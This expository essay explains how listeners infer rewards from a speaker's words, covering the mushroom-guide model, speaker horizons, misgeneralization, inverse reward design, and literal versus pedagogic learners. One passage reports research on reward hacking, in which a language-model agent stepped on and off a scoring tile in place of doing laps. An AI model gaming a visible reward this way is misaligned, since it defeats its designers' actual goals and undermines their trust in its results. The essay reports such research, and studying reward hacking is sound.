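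| Utterance | This patch | Unseen patch | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Spotted is +2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.99 | **0.81** | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 | **0.84** | 0.91 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 | **1.08** |

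At H = 2, exaggerating about spots is best, though a guide who refused to say anything false would already warn about blue instead. The warning about blue is a compromise that keeps the tourist away from the worst mushroom here and will be useful at most other patches.

"Green is +2" doesn't help with the current choice, so the tourist picks at random. Compared with the warning about blue, it leads to a reward that is on average 1.16 lower now and 0.32 higher at each later patch, so its total is higher once there are at least four later patches. The remark about green helps more at unseen patches, even though both weights have a size of 2, because it tells the tourist what to take, while a tourist who only knows to avoid blue still has to guess among the rest.

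Sumers and colleagues repeated the simulation at all 84 patches with horizons from 1 to 10. Instructions did better at short horizons and descriptions at long ones, and speakers who could use both ended up using only descriptions. In the earlier version of the model, this happened at every horizon above 2. Speakers who could only give instructions stayed focused on the patch in view even at a horizon of 10, because changing "take the solid green one" to "take the spotted green one" adds only 0.25 at each unseen patch.

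Instructions do better in larger patches. An instruction can always pick out the best option, but a description of one feature often can't when there are many options. If all nine mushrooms are present, "take the spotted green one" earns 3, while the best description, "green is +2", earns 1.99. A larger patch is also more likely to contain the mushroom the guide named, with a chance of one in three for three mushrooms and five in nine for five. With nine, every patch is the same, and the instruction is best at any horizon.

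### A speaker who considers every option

Sumers and colleagues had already tested a wider view of the listener's choices in their 2021 paper, without a horizon and with descriptions only. In the paper's third simulation, speakers chose remarks as if the listener were choosing among all nine options at once. The listener then used those remarks at the 84 ordinary patches.

The combined speaker, which maximises the listener's expected reward, made true remarks 53 per cent of the time, up from 36, and the listener's reward across all patches rose from 0.522 to 0.949. With the action speaker, which is scored only on whether the listener picks the best option, the reward rose less, from 0.486 to 0.748. This speaker concentrated on the equivalent of the spotted green mushroom, exaggerating the value of spots or understating the value of red, and such remarks help little at a patch without that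 mushroom. When the speakers made no slips, the combined speaker always said "green is +2" and earned 1.28. For the action speaker, that remark and the false "spotted is +2" scored equally well, and it earned 0.958.

A longer horizon discourages falsehoods that help at one patch and mislead at others, but only a speaker who also values truth has a reason to avoid exaggerations that help everywhere. In the table above, "spotted is +2" scores higher than the true "spotted is +1" at unseen patches too, by 0.64 to 0.56. A listener who sometimes picks at random benefits from a stronger claim wherever they go. The combined speaker becomes fully truthful partly because green, the most useful feature to mention, is already at the top of the scale. If the menu went up to +3, "green is +3" would score slightly higher than the truth.

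### What one number leaves out

The formula needs a distribution of future patches that the guide and the tourist both know. Suppose the guide knows that the tourist is heading to a wood where nothing green grows. "Green is +2" then yields −1 per patch, the same as silence, and "blue is −2" yields −0.11. The guide's weights and horizon are the same as before, but the best remark is different. A tourist who expects green mushrooms would struggle to see why the guide talked about blue.

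The later patches may also resemble the current one. A commuter who faces the same timetable every morning can tell a friend "take the 8.15" and be right for years. If every future choice is the same as the present one, U_future equals U_present and H drops out of the formula. How general a remark should be therefore depends on both the number of future choices and how much the options will vary.

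An instruction can also apply to more than one occasion. The survey *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* distinguishes instructions for the current situation from general if-then rules, which apply whenever their conditions are met, regardless of when the teacher gives them. One such rule, "Take a green one whenever you see one", would earn 1.29 at unseen patches, slightly more than "green is +2". The link between instructions and short horizons therefore comes partly from the decision to let instructions name only a single kind of mushroom.

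People may also leave out the reasons for an instruction because short messages are easier to pass on. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) told participants that purple berries were poisonous to an invented people, the Glerks, and asked them to imagine teaching a Glerk child about the island. Other versions used rivers, trees, bushes and caves. Each later group learned only from what the previous group had written, for four generations in all. Over the generations, bare directives like "Don't eat the purple berries" became more common and the reasons dropped out, partly because later teachers had never heard them. Advice to a child about the dangers of an island is meant to last, so a bare directive is weak evidence of a short horizon. The horizon formula has no penalty for longer messages, though one would be simple to add.

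A harder problem is that the speaker may not know which decision the listener faces. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, represent this uncertainty with a list of possible decisions, each weighted by how likely the listener is to face it. The speaker then maximises

Σ pᵢ × [expected reward in decision i after hearing u]

where pᵢ is the weight of decision i. The horizon formula is a special case, which gives the visible patch a weight of 1/H and spreads the rest over the other patches in proportion to P(A′).

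In the main example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and the fire needed both the thatch and the drought. Bob, a neighbour who also has a thatched roof, asks Alice why it happened. He thinks four explanations are equally likely: the thatch alone, the drought alone, both together, or either one by itself. Either "because of the thatch" or "because of the drought" would rule out one of the four, but if Bob is deciding whether to replace his roof, the thatch is more useful to mention. With the example's payoffs and β = 1, the probability that Bob replaces his roof is 73 per cent after he hears about the thatch and 58 per cent after he hears about the drought.

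Alice's uncertainty about Bob's plans sometimes doesn't change what she should say. She should still mention the thatch even if Bob might secretly want his house to burn down for the insurance. But if he might instead be deciding whether to move somewhere wetter, and Alice thinks the two decisions are equally likely, the thatch and the drought are equally useful to mention. If Bob already knows that the drought was a cause, the thatch is more useful, because only that would be new to him. Even if Bob has just one decision to make (H = 1), Alice may have to choose a remark that suits a range of decisions. A broadly useful remark can therefore come from a speaker who has a single decision in mind but doesn't know which one it is.

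People seem to work out which decision a questioner faces. *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, by Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins, describes a scenario in which a friend asks "Do you have a blanket?" The person asked has no blanket, but has a sleeping bag, a pillow, a carpet and some bubble wrap. The sleeping bag is the best offer if the friend is having people to stay, and the bubble wrap is best if the friend is packing a mirror. The paper's model infers which of four or five decisions the questioner faces and picks the answer that helps most. Its predictions agreed well with the answers participants wrote in two experiments, one with 162 people and the other with 130, including their tendency to mention only the relevant alternative. The model took the usefulness of each item from other people's ratings, so the experiments mainly tested how people use such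 judgements.

Often the speaker can't list the decisions the listener might face. For these cases, Harding and colleagues use a general test in which the listener must choose, across many imagined situations, which factor to change to alter the outcome. An explanation is good if it improves the listener's score. With this test, the speaker doesn't have to guess the listener's plans, but it assumes that the listener will need control over the outcome.

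A richer notion of scope would replace H with weights on the decisions a remark is meant to serve, and with conditions such as "when I'm paying for the ticket myself". It would also have to cover choices that depend on each other. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) considers explanations of how to do things, such as find a building on a campus. A wrong turn on the way changes every later choice, so the speaker can't value the first decision separately from the rest.

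Finally, the formula allows one remark and no reply. A guide who can speak again at the next patch has less reason to teach at this one, and a listener who is unsure what a remark covers can ask. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models the choice between acting and asking as a trade-off between uncertainty about the speaker's goal and the downsides of the available actions. On that view, an assistant might reasonably guess when choosing a sandwich but ask before buying a non-refundable ticket.

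## What goes wrong when an utterance is taken as the whole reward

At the patch of three red mushrooms, "spotted is +1" was the most useful true thing the guide could say. Suppose the tourist remembers it, walks on alone and comes to a patch with a spotted blue mushroom (−1), a solid green one (+2) and a striped red one (−1). A literal listener values the spotted mushroom at 1 and the other two at 0, as before. With β = 3, the tourist takes the spotted blue one 91 per cent of the time and each of the others 4.5 per cent, so the expected reward is

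0.909 × (−1) + 0.045 × 2 + 0.045 × (−1) ≈ −0.86

A tourist who had heard nothing would pick at random and earn 0. Hearing the remark leaves the tourist worse off, even though it was true, the guide meant well and the tourist understood the words. This is misgeneralization, which means applying what one learned from an utterance to a new situation where it leads to bad choices.

Such patches are a minority. At 44 of the 84 patches, the remark gives the tourist a higher expected reward than a random pick would. It makes no difference at 27 and lowers the expected reward at 13. Twelve of those 13 contain the spotted blue mushroom, which has the best texture but the worst colour.

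At the patch in the example, the tourist does worse the more reliably they pursue what they think they want. Their expected reward falls from 0 at β = 0 to −0.36 at β = 1 and −0.86 at β = 3, and it approaches −1 as β grows. Averaged over all patches, the tourist does better with a higher β, and the expected reward approaches 0.64. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that for a very capable AI in a complex environment, doing worse by pursuing the wrong reward more reliably becomes the normal case. They prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing almost any fixed reward for outcomes leads to much worse results than random behaviour. A robot with random controls just falls over, while a highly capable one can find extreme strategies that wrongly receive a high reward. The mushroom world has only nine options, so it leaves little room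 for such strategies.

### Exaggerations and repeated instructions

Besides ignoring colour because the guide hadn't mentioned it, the tourist can make the mistake of taking an exaggeration at face value. Suppose the guide has said "solid is +2" to steer the tourist to a solid red mushroom. If the next patch has a solid blue mushroom (−2), a spotted red one (+1) and a striped green one (+1), the tourist takes the solid blue one 99.5 per cent of the time and earns −1.99 on average. If the guide had made the true remark, "solid is 0", the tourist would have chosen at random and averaged 0. Over all 84 patches, a tourist who takes "solid is +2" at face value averages exactly 0, the same as if the guide had said nothing.

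Exaggerating the value of a good feature does less harm on its own, but it can mislead the tourist when they have to weigh that feature against another. Suppose the tourist has heard the false "spotted is +2" and later the true "green is +2", and is choosing among a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid green one (+2) and a striped blue one (−3). The first two now look equally good, and the tourist earns 1.49 on average. With the true value for spots, they would nearly always take the green one and earn an average of 1.94.

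Instructions also lead listeners to repeat the named action when something better is available. "Take the spotted red one" applies at 28 patches, and 13 of them also have a spotted green or solid green mushroom. At those 13, an obedient tourist gives up 1.54 on average, but still gets a mushroom worth +1 because the instruction names one exact kind. "The JetBlue one" identifies a flight only by its airline, and the next JetBlue flight may cost three times as much.

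An honest guide prevents only the mistakes that come from exaggeration. The spotted blue mushroom catches a tourist whose guide never said anything false.

### Why being unsure may not help

It may seem that the tourist would do better by admitting that they don't know what blue is worth. The literal listener of Sumers and colleagues already does, since it treats all five possible weights for blue as equally likely. But it chooses by expected value, and because a mushroom's value is a sum of weights, its expected value depends only on the average of each weight:

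E[w · φ(a)] = E[w] · φ(a)

The spotted blue mushroom therefore has an expected value of 1 + (−2 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 2)/5 = 1. A tourist who is certain that colours are worth nothing also values it at 1. The two tourists behave identically at every patch, whatever their β.

A different expected value for blue would change the choice. A tourist who suspects that blue food is bad, and expects blue to be worth −1, sees no difference between the three mushrooms and picks at random. Uncertainty about the value of blue matters only to a tourist who avoids risk, asks questions or keeps learning.

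Avoiding risk doesn't help at this patch. As far as the tourist knows, the spotted blue mushroom could be worth anything from −1 to 3, and each of the others anything from −4 to 4. A tourist who judges each mushroom by its worst case takes the spotted blue one even more reliably than before. Caution helps only if there is a safe alternative, such as walking away and getting 0 for certain. A cautious tourist would then avoid the loss, but would also walk away from a spotted green mushroom, the best one there is, because they know only that it is worth at least −1.

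Asking works much better. Learning that blue is worth −2 raises the expected reward from −0.86 to 0.46, and learning that green is worth +2 raises it to 1.85. A tourist who was sure that colours are worth nothing would see no reason to ask.

The tourist can also learn from the mistake. If they eat the spotted blue mushroom, find that it is worth −1 and trust the guide about spots, they can work out that blue is worth −2. A tourist who was certain that blue is worth 0 would have to explain the bad meal some other way. Sumers and colleagues model a listener who keeps learning with Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one set of weights at random from those it still considers possible and acts as if that set were true. A tourist who did this would take the spotted blue mushroom only 47 per cent of the time on the first visit and earn −0.20.

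### Rewards that a designer writes down

Programmers face the guide's problem when they write a reward function for a machine. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. Alice wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 more to avoid a stop and $3 more to avoid flying overnight. She first tells her shopping program to minimise the price, and it picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks she has finished. Nothing on the list of flights made her think of overnight flights, so the next time the program buys a cheap overnight flight that she would have paid more to avoid.

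In the main example of *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), Alice writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She doesn't think of lava, and a robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through it. Her formula is a proxy reward, which produces good behaviour in the situations she had in mind but may differ from her true reward. The paper proposed that a robot should treat a proxy as evidence about what its designer wants.

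Their method starts from a model of the designer, who tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, M, where she expects the robot to work:

P(proxy | w, M) ∝ exp(β × w · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature total of the behaviour that the proxy produces in M, so w · φ̃ is how good that behaviour really is. A higher β means a more skilful designer. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to get a posterior, an updated probability for every candidate true reward:

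P(w | proxy, M) ∝ P(proxy | w, M) × P(w)

As Sumers and colleagues point out, Alice in this model is like a guide with a horizon of one. She differs from the guide in giving a whole reward function rather than a single remark.

The exact calculation takes a lot of computing, because the robot has to work out how it would behave under every proxy that Alice could have written. As a shortcut, the robot can plan a route on the training map with the actual proxy, treat that route as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and apply inverse reinforcement learning. The shortcut shows that the method learns only from the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. The training map has no lava, so every possible weight on lava leads to the same route, and the robot remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

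If the robot then maximised expected reward, it would make no use of that uncertainty, just as the literal listener does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had it draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst case across the sample. Unlike expected value, a worst case is only meaningful relative to some reference point. If the robot counts one option as exactly 0, it will choose that option, like the tourist who always walks away, unless another is better under every sampled set of weights. The average features of the behaviour in training worked best as the reference point.

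The tests used simulated grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test map. When each type of terrain had its own indicator, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava, while the literal robot often didn't. The method also helped when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave different readings for lava, one indicating grass and the other the target. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors registered as one.

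In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 noisy measurements per square. It did about as well as before when Alice's reward used the raw measurements, but all the robots did worse when the reward used a program that sorted squares into dirt, grass and target, because the program sometimes mistook lava for the target.

Caution works on these maps because there is usually a familiar way around the lava. The tourist has no such option at the second patch, where every mushroom is a gamble. Caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. The designers in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show how well the model fits the rewards that people write.

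Later methods build caution into training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a way to train a system against the whole set of proxies that remain sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

This failure also appears in language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put models from 2025 into text versions of simple safety tests, in which the visible reward differs from a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In one test, the agent should do laps of a track and earns points for stepping on arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini instead stepped on and off the same tile. The prompts didn't state the goal, so the model partly had to guess it. But telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden score only from about −9 to 22, out of a possible 45 or so. Training smaller models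 on the visible reward raised that reward without improving the hidden score.

### Asking about what the proxy left out

Inverse reward design lets Alice's program infer from her formula only that the $7 flight was the best on the list, not how much she minds flying overnight. Mindermann and colleagues have the program offer her a choice between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but by choosing the second she shows that she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight. In their simulations, as few as five questions, each offering a small set of randomly chosen reward functions, led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the questions to be informative helped further.

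Another approach is to look for situations that expose the gap between the stated reward and the true one. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method that shows the designer new environments, chosen for how much her answer would reveal about the true reward, and she revises the reward in response. In a simplified driving task, these tended to be situations where the current reward failed, and the car's behaviour in unseen traffic improved faster. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies a similar idea to training without a designer's involvement. An agent rewarded for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the corner can learn to go to the corner instead. An adversary that looks for the agent's worst failures will move the cheese somewhere else.

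A robot that learns from demonstrations needs to know which of the person's omissions to ask about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person always keeps the cup upright but moves it past a laptop at varying distances, either because they don't care about the laptop or because they are busy with the cup. The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, uses a language model to discard those that people are unlikely to care about, and asks the person for new demonstrations in which they pay attention to the rest.

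In their study, 12 people taught a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, new demonstrations improved the learned reward by an average of 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible results. Without that explanation, new demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.018, and letting people watch the robot's current behaviour first was hardly better. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested how well people respond to the question. The team tested the detection of neglected features only in simulation.

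### One reward for each environment

A designer usually tries to write one reward that works in all the training environments, and fixing the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. The robot treats each one as evidence about a single true reward, using the designer model from inverse reward design:

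P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(proxyₙ | w, Mₙ)

Each proxy only has to work in its own environment. Similarly, a guide who walked with the tourist from patch to patch could make whichever remark helped at each patch, and the tourist could combine the remarks afterwards.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people who set rewards for navigating five grid maps, and 60 who set them for a robot arm moving around a person and a vase. Participants saw the route they were supposed to produce and adjusted sliders until the robot followed it. Averaged over both tasks, writing separate rewards took 51 per cent less time than writing a joint one. It also reduced regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, by 70 per cent in new environments, and people found it much easier. Separate rewards still did better when the researchers applied the same Bayesian inference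 to the joint reward, so the inference alone doesn't explain the lower regret.

In further experiments on grid maps, the advantage of separate rewards was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With only two types per map, both methods were easy, and with all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as a joint one. Separate rewards led to lower regret whether there were three maps or nine, but the time saved was significant only with five maps. The researchers also found that a map is easy to write a reward for when many different rewards produce the right route, but the reward written for it then gives little information about the true reward.

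The robot in these studies plans with the average of its posterior and so ignores its remaining uncertainty. It still does well because evidence from several environments shifts that average. A tourist who has heard useful remarks at several patches with different colours will no longer expect blue to be worth 0.

One limitation is that participants copied a route on the screen. People who have to decide for themselves what counts as good behaviour may find the task harder and make different mistakes.

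### What the robot knows and the listener doesn't

All these versions of reward design assume that the robot knows which environment each reward was for. Alice's robot, for example, has her training map. A listener can usually see the choice in front of the speaker, but can't see how far beyond that choice the speaker was thinking. Sumers and colleagues identify this unknown horizon as the main difference between learning from language and inverse reward design.

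The difference matters most when someone mentions something that isn't there. Suppose the guide says "green is +2" at a patch with no green mushrooms. A tourist who assumes, as inverse reward design would, that the remark was only about this patch can only conclude that the guide made a mistake or that the choice hardly matters. They learn nothing about green's value, which is the most useful fact in the mushroom world. Likewise, if Alice had thought of the pot of gold and added a bonus for it, but the training map had no gold, her robot would disregard the bonus because it made no difference to the route.

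People often use language for this purpose, for example to warn a visitor about a poisonous mushroom that neither of them can see. Some recent work on robots tries to learn what carries over to new situations. *GIFT* (2026) ties the learned reward to the person's high-level intent, so that the robot relies less on patterns that happened to hold in training. But a listener who treats every remark as general advice will also apply "spotted is +1" generally, and will choose the spotted blue mushroom again.

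## Inferring the reward when the speaker's horizon is known, assumed or unknown

A listener can go wrong by treating every remark as general advice or as only about the patch in view. A pragmatic listener can do better by asking why the guide chose those words, but the answer depends on how many decisions the guide had in mind.

### The equations

The listener starts from a model of how the speaker chooses:

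S₁(u | w, A, H) = exp(β × U(u)) / Σ exp(β × U(u′))

This is the probability that a speaker with weights w and horizon H says u at patch A. It is the softmax rule again, with U(u) taken from the horizon formula. The sum runs over every remark u′ the speaker could have made.

If the listener knows H, Bayes' rule gives

L₁(w | u, A, H) ∝ S₁(u | w, A, H) × P(w)

P(w) is the probability the listener assigned to the weights w before hearing the remark, and L₁ is the probability afterward. This inference is inverse reward design with a remark in place of the reward formula a programmer writes. A listener who assumes a horizon uses the same equation with a guessed value of H.

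A latent-horizon listener considers several horizons at once:

L₁(w | u, A) ∝ P(w) × Σ_H P(H) × S₁(u | w, A, H)

P(H) is how likely the listener thought horizon H was before the remark, and the sum runs over all the horizons the listener considers possible. A set of weights therefore stays plausible if a speaker with those weights would have made the remark under at least one likely horizon. Sumers and colleagues use the horizons 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 and give each a prior probability of 1/6. With 15,625 candidate reward functions, the listener considers 93,750 combinations of reward function and horizon.

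The listener picks a mushroom by averaging each weight over the result and applying the softmax rule. The average for an unmentioned feature always stays at 0 for a literal listener but can move for a pragmatic one, and how far it should move depends on the horizon.

### What the listener can learn from silence about green

In the patch of three red mushrooms, the guide again says "spotted is +1". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the guide's only other possible remark was "green is +2", and that the tourist knows every weight except green's, which is equally likely to be 0 or +2. There will be one later patch, with a solid green mushroom and a spotted red one. The guide plans for a literal listener, and both have a β of 3.

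Consider a guide who thinks only about the present patch. "Spotted is +1" earns 0.864 there and "green is +2" earns 0, whatever green is worth. The guide therefore says "spotted is +1" with probability

exp(3 × 0.864) / (exp(3 × 0.864) + exp(0)) = 13.36 / 14.36 ≈ 0.930

This is the same for both values of green, so the remark is no evidence about green, and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

A guide who thinks only about the later patch compares the remarks differently. After "spotted is +1", a literal listener values the spotted red mushroom at 1 and the solid green one at 0, and takes the spotted red 95.3 per cent of the time. After "green is +2", the listener takes the solid green 99.8 per cent of the time. The results depend on what green is really worth:

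| | Green is worth +2 | Green is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after "spotted is +1" | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Reward after "green is +2" | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Chance that the guide says "spotted is +1" | 0.055 | 0.945 |

The two remarks differ by 0.95 in either column, but in opposite directions. The chances in the last row are therefore 1/(1 + exp(3 × 0.95)) = 1/18.3 and 17.3/18.3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that green is worth +2 is now

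(0.5 × 0.055) / (0.5 × 0.055 + 0.5 × 0.945) ≈ 0.055

or about 5 per cent. A guide who cared about the later patch and knew that green was valuable would almost certainly have mentioned it.

If the tourist thinks the two kinds of guide are equally likely, the chance of hearing "spotted is +1" is (0.930 + 0.055)/2 = 0.493 when green is worth +2, and (0.930 + 0.945)/2 = 0.938 when green is worth 0. The probability that green is worth +2 is then 0.493/(0.493 + 0.938), or about 34 per cent.

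The tourist also learns about the guide's horizon. A guide who thinks only about the present makes this remark 93 per cent of the time, and one who thinks only about the future makes it half the time, averaged over the two values of green. The remark therefore raises the probability that the guide is present-minded from 50 to 65 per cent.

Most speakers probably care about both the present and the future. Under the horizon formula, a guide with H = 2 gives the two patches equal weight, and a tourist who knows this puts the chance that green is valuable at 33 per cent. With H = 4 and three later patches of the same kind, the tourist puts it at 16 per cent.

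Suppose the guide had said "green is +2" instead. A tourist who is sure that the guide thinks only about the present still gives +2 a probability of 50 per cent, while one who is sure that the guide thinks only about the future gives it 95 per cent. A tourist who considers the two kinds of guide equally likely gives it 89 per cent. Doubt about the horizon makes the tourist much more cautious about what the guide left out, but only slightly less confident when the guide does mention green. This is because a guide who thinks only about the present has a good reason to leave green out at a patch of red mushrooms and no good reason to mention it.

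### Simulated listeners with right and wrong horizons

In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers and colleagues ran the full calculation at all 84 patches. The speaker could use instructions or descriptions and rarely chose a poor one (β = 10). The simulations compared each pragmatic listener with the literal listener by the average reward each would earn at unseen patches.

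When the listener knew the horizon, pragmatic inference helped most with short-horizon speakers, because long-horizon speakers already choose remarks that serve a literal listener well in other choices. In *How to talk so your robot will learn*, an earlier version of the main mushroom paper, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) prove that lengthening a speaker's horizon never lowers the listener's expected reward at unseen patches.

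The same paper proves that an instruction from a speaker with H = 1 is exactly as informative as watching the speaker pick. Suppose the guide can name only mushrooms in the patch. The literal listener takes whichever mushroom the guide names, so the instruction's value is the value of that mushroom. The speaker's softmax over instructions is therefore the same as a softmax over mushrooms, and inferring a reward from these instructions is ambiguous in all the same ways as inferring it from a pick.

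The 2022 simulations also included listeners that assumed the wrong horizon. The speaker had H = 1, while the listeners assumed horizons up to 10. Those that assumed too long a horizon did worse than the literal listener, which does not reason about the speaker at all.

Suppose, for example, that the guide says "take the spotted red one" at a patch that also has a solid red and a striped blue mushroom. If H = 1, the guide has compared the spotted red mushroom with only those two, and the tourist should conclude nothing about green. A listener who assumes a long horizon will look for a reason to name a mushroom that two-thirds of later patches won't contain. The instruction is most useful at later patches if the spotted red mushroom is one of the best of all nine kinds, so the listener lowers its estimate of green and will pass over the spotted green and solid green mushrooms, which are both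 better than the spotted red one.

Inferring the horizon removed most of this danger. The latent-horizon listener drew more conservative conclusions than one who knew the horizon, but reliably did better than the literal listener. The simulations didn't include the opposite mistake, in which a listener assumes H = 1 but the speaker is giving general advice.

### The form of the utterance as evidence about the horizon

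Because short horizons favour instructions and long ones favour descriptions, a listener can use the form of an utterance to estimate H. Take the five utterances from the earlier table for the patch with a spotted red, a solid red and a striped blue mushroom. Suppose an onlooker who already knows all the weights wants to work out only whether the guide's horizon is 1, 2, 4 or 10, and thinks each equally likely. If the guide's β is 3, the chance of each utterance under each horizon follows from its value there:

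| | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "take the spotted red one" | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Probability of H after hearing it | 54% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Chance of "green is +2" | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Probability of H after hearing it | 0.3% | 9% | 33% | 58% |

A remark's content matters as well as its form. "Spotted is +1" is also a description, but it is useful both for this choice and for others, so it leaves the probabilities of the four horizons at 29, 32, 23 and 16 per cent.

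A real listener has to infer the horizon and the reward weights together. In an example by Sumers and colleagues, an instruction and a description both show that the spotted red mushroom is the best in the patch. After the instruction, the latent-horizon listener favours a short horizon and remains uncertain which feature made the mushroom good. After the description "spotted is +1", it favours a horizon longer than 1 and infers that spots in particular are valuable. Descriptions also affect its beliefs about features they don't mention. After "green is +2", it assigns low probability to any texture being worth as much as +2 or as little as −2, because the speaker might then have mentioned that texture instead.

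### The case for not assuming a teacher

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that when a robot doesn't know whether a person is trying to teach it, the safer assumption is that they aren't. In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal. The robot knows it may use the pavement and is trying to learn whether it may also cross the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who only wants to reach the goal takes both routes equally often, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

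Suppose the person takes the pavement, and the robot thought beforehand that grass was as likely to be allowed as not. A robot that assumes the person isn't teaching puts the chance that grass is allowed at 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one in three. A robot that assumes the person is teaching rules out that possibility. Like not mentioning green, staying off the grass is weak evidence unless the person was trying to teach.

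Their theorem covers any game in which the person and the robot share one payoff, V, such as the robot's reward or the accuracy of its guess. It involves two people and two robots:

- h₀ is the "literal" person, who acts on her preferences without trying to teach.
- r₀ is the literal robot, the best response to h₀, meaning that no other robot does better with her.
- h₁ is the "pedagogic" person, who does at least as well with r₀ as h₀ does.
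- r₁ is the pedagogic robot, the best response to h₁.

The theorem says that

V(h₁, r₁) ≥ V(h₁, r₀) ≥ V(h₀, r₀) ≥ V(h₀, r₁)

Each inequality follows from one of the definitions. r₁ does at least as well with h₁ as any other robot does, h₁ does at least as well with r₀ as h₀ does, and r₀ does at least as well with h₀ as any other robot does. The person doesn't have to be rational, but the robot has to respond perfectly to a correct model of her.

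It follows that a literal robot with a teacher never does worse than a pedagogic robot with someone who isn't teaching. The literal robot also has the better worst case, since r₀ never gets less than V(h₀, r₀) and r₁ may get only V(h₀, r₁). But the literal robot may do worse on average. For example, it could get 5 with a teacher and 4 with someone who isn't teaching, while the pedagogic robot gets 10 and 3. These payoffs satisfy all three inequalities. If half of all people teach, the pedagogic robot averages 6.5 and the literal one 4.5, because misreading a teacher lowers the payoff by 5 and misreading someone who isn't teaching lowers it by only 1.

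The human data are stronger evidence. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people, who moved around a grid with a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive the learner's points. This second group tended to visit several safe colours and loop over safe tiles.

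As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot inferred the reward less accurately from people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did from people who were. More surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach. It did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers differed from the model.

Part of the explanation is that people vary. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the participants with a learner to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot still did better than the literal one, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

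Their literal robot is different from the literal listener of the mushroom game. The robot reasons about why the person acted, but assumes that she was only pursuing her own reward. Its nearest counterpart is a pragmatic listener who assumes H = 1, because an instruction at H = 1 is equivalent to a pick. But the theorem doesn't automatically transfer to horizons, because a long-horizon guide plans for a listener who takes words literally, and may not do better with a listener who assumes H = 1.

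Reading every speaker literally also has drawbacks. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, simulated learners who had to pick up a language from a speaker who leaves out whatever a reasoning listener could fill in. Learners with a model of the speaker were much more successful than those without one, who struggled.

### Inferring the horizon instead of assuming it

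Sumers and colleagues reply to Milli and Dragan that the listener doesn't have to choose between the two assumptions, because it can infer the horizon together with the reward. If the model of how speakers choose words is correct, and P(H) matches how common each horizon is, then a latent-horizon listener who always takes the option with the highest expected value will do at least as well on average as any other listener. With remarks from real people, inferring the horizon even worked slightly better at unseen patches than knowing it.

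Milli and Dragan had tried something similar, giving the pedagogic robot a model in which people mix teaching with ordinary behaviour. The model predicted people's demonstrations much better, but the robot's estimates of the reward were no more accurate.

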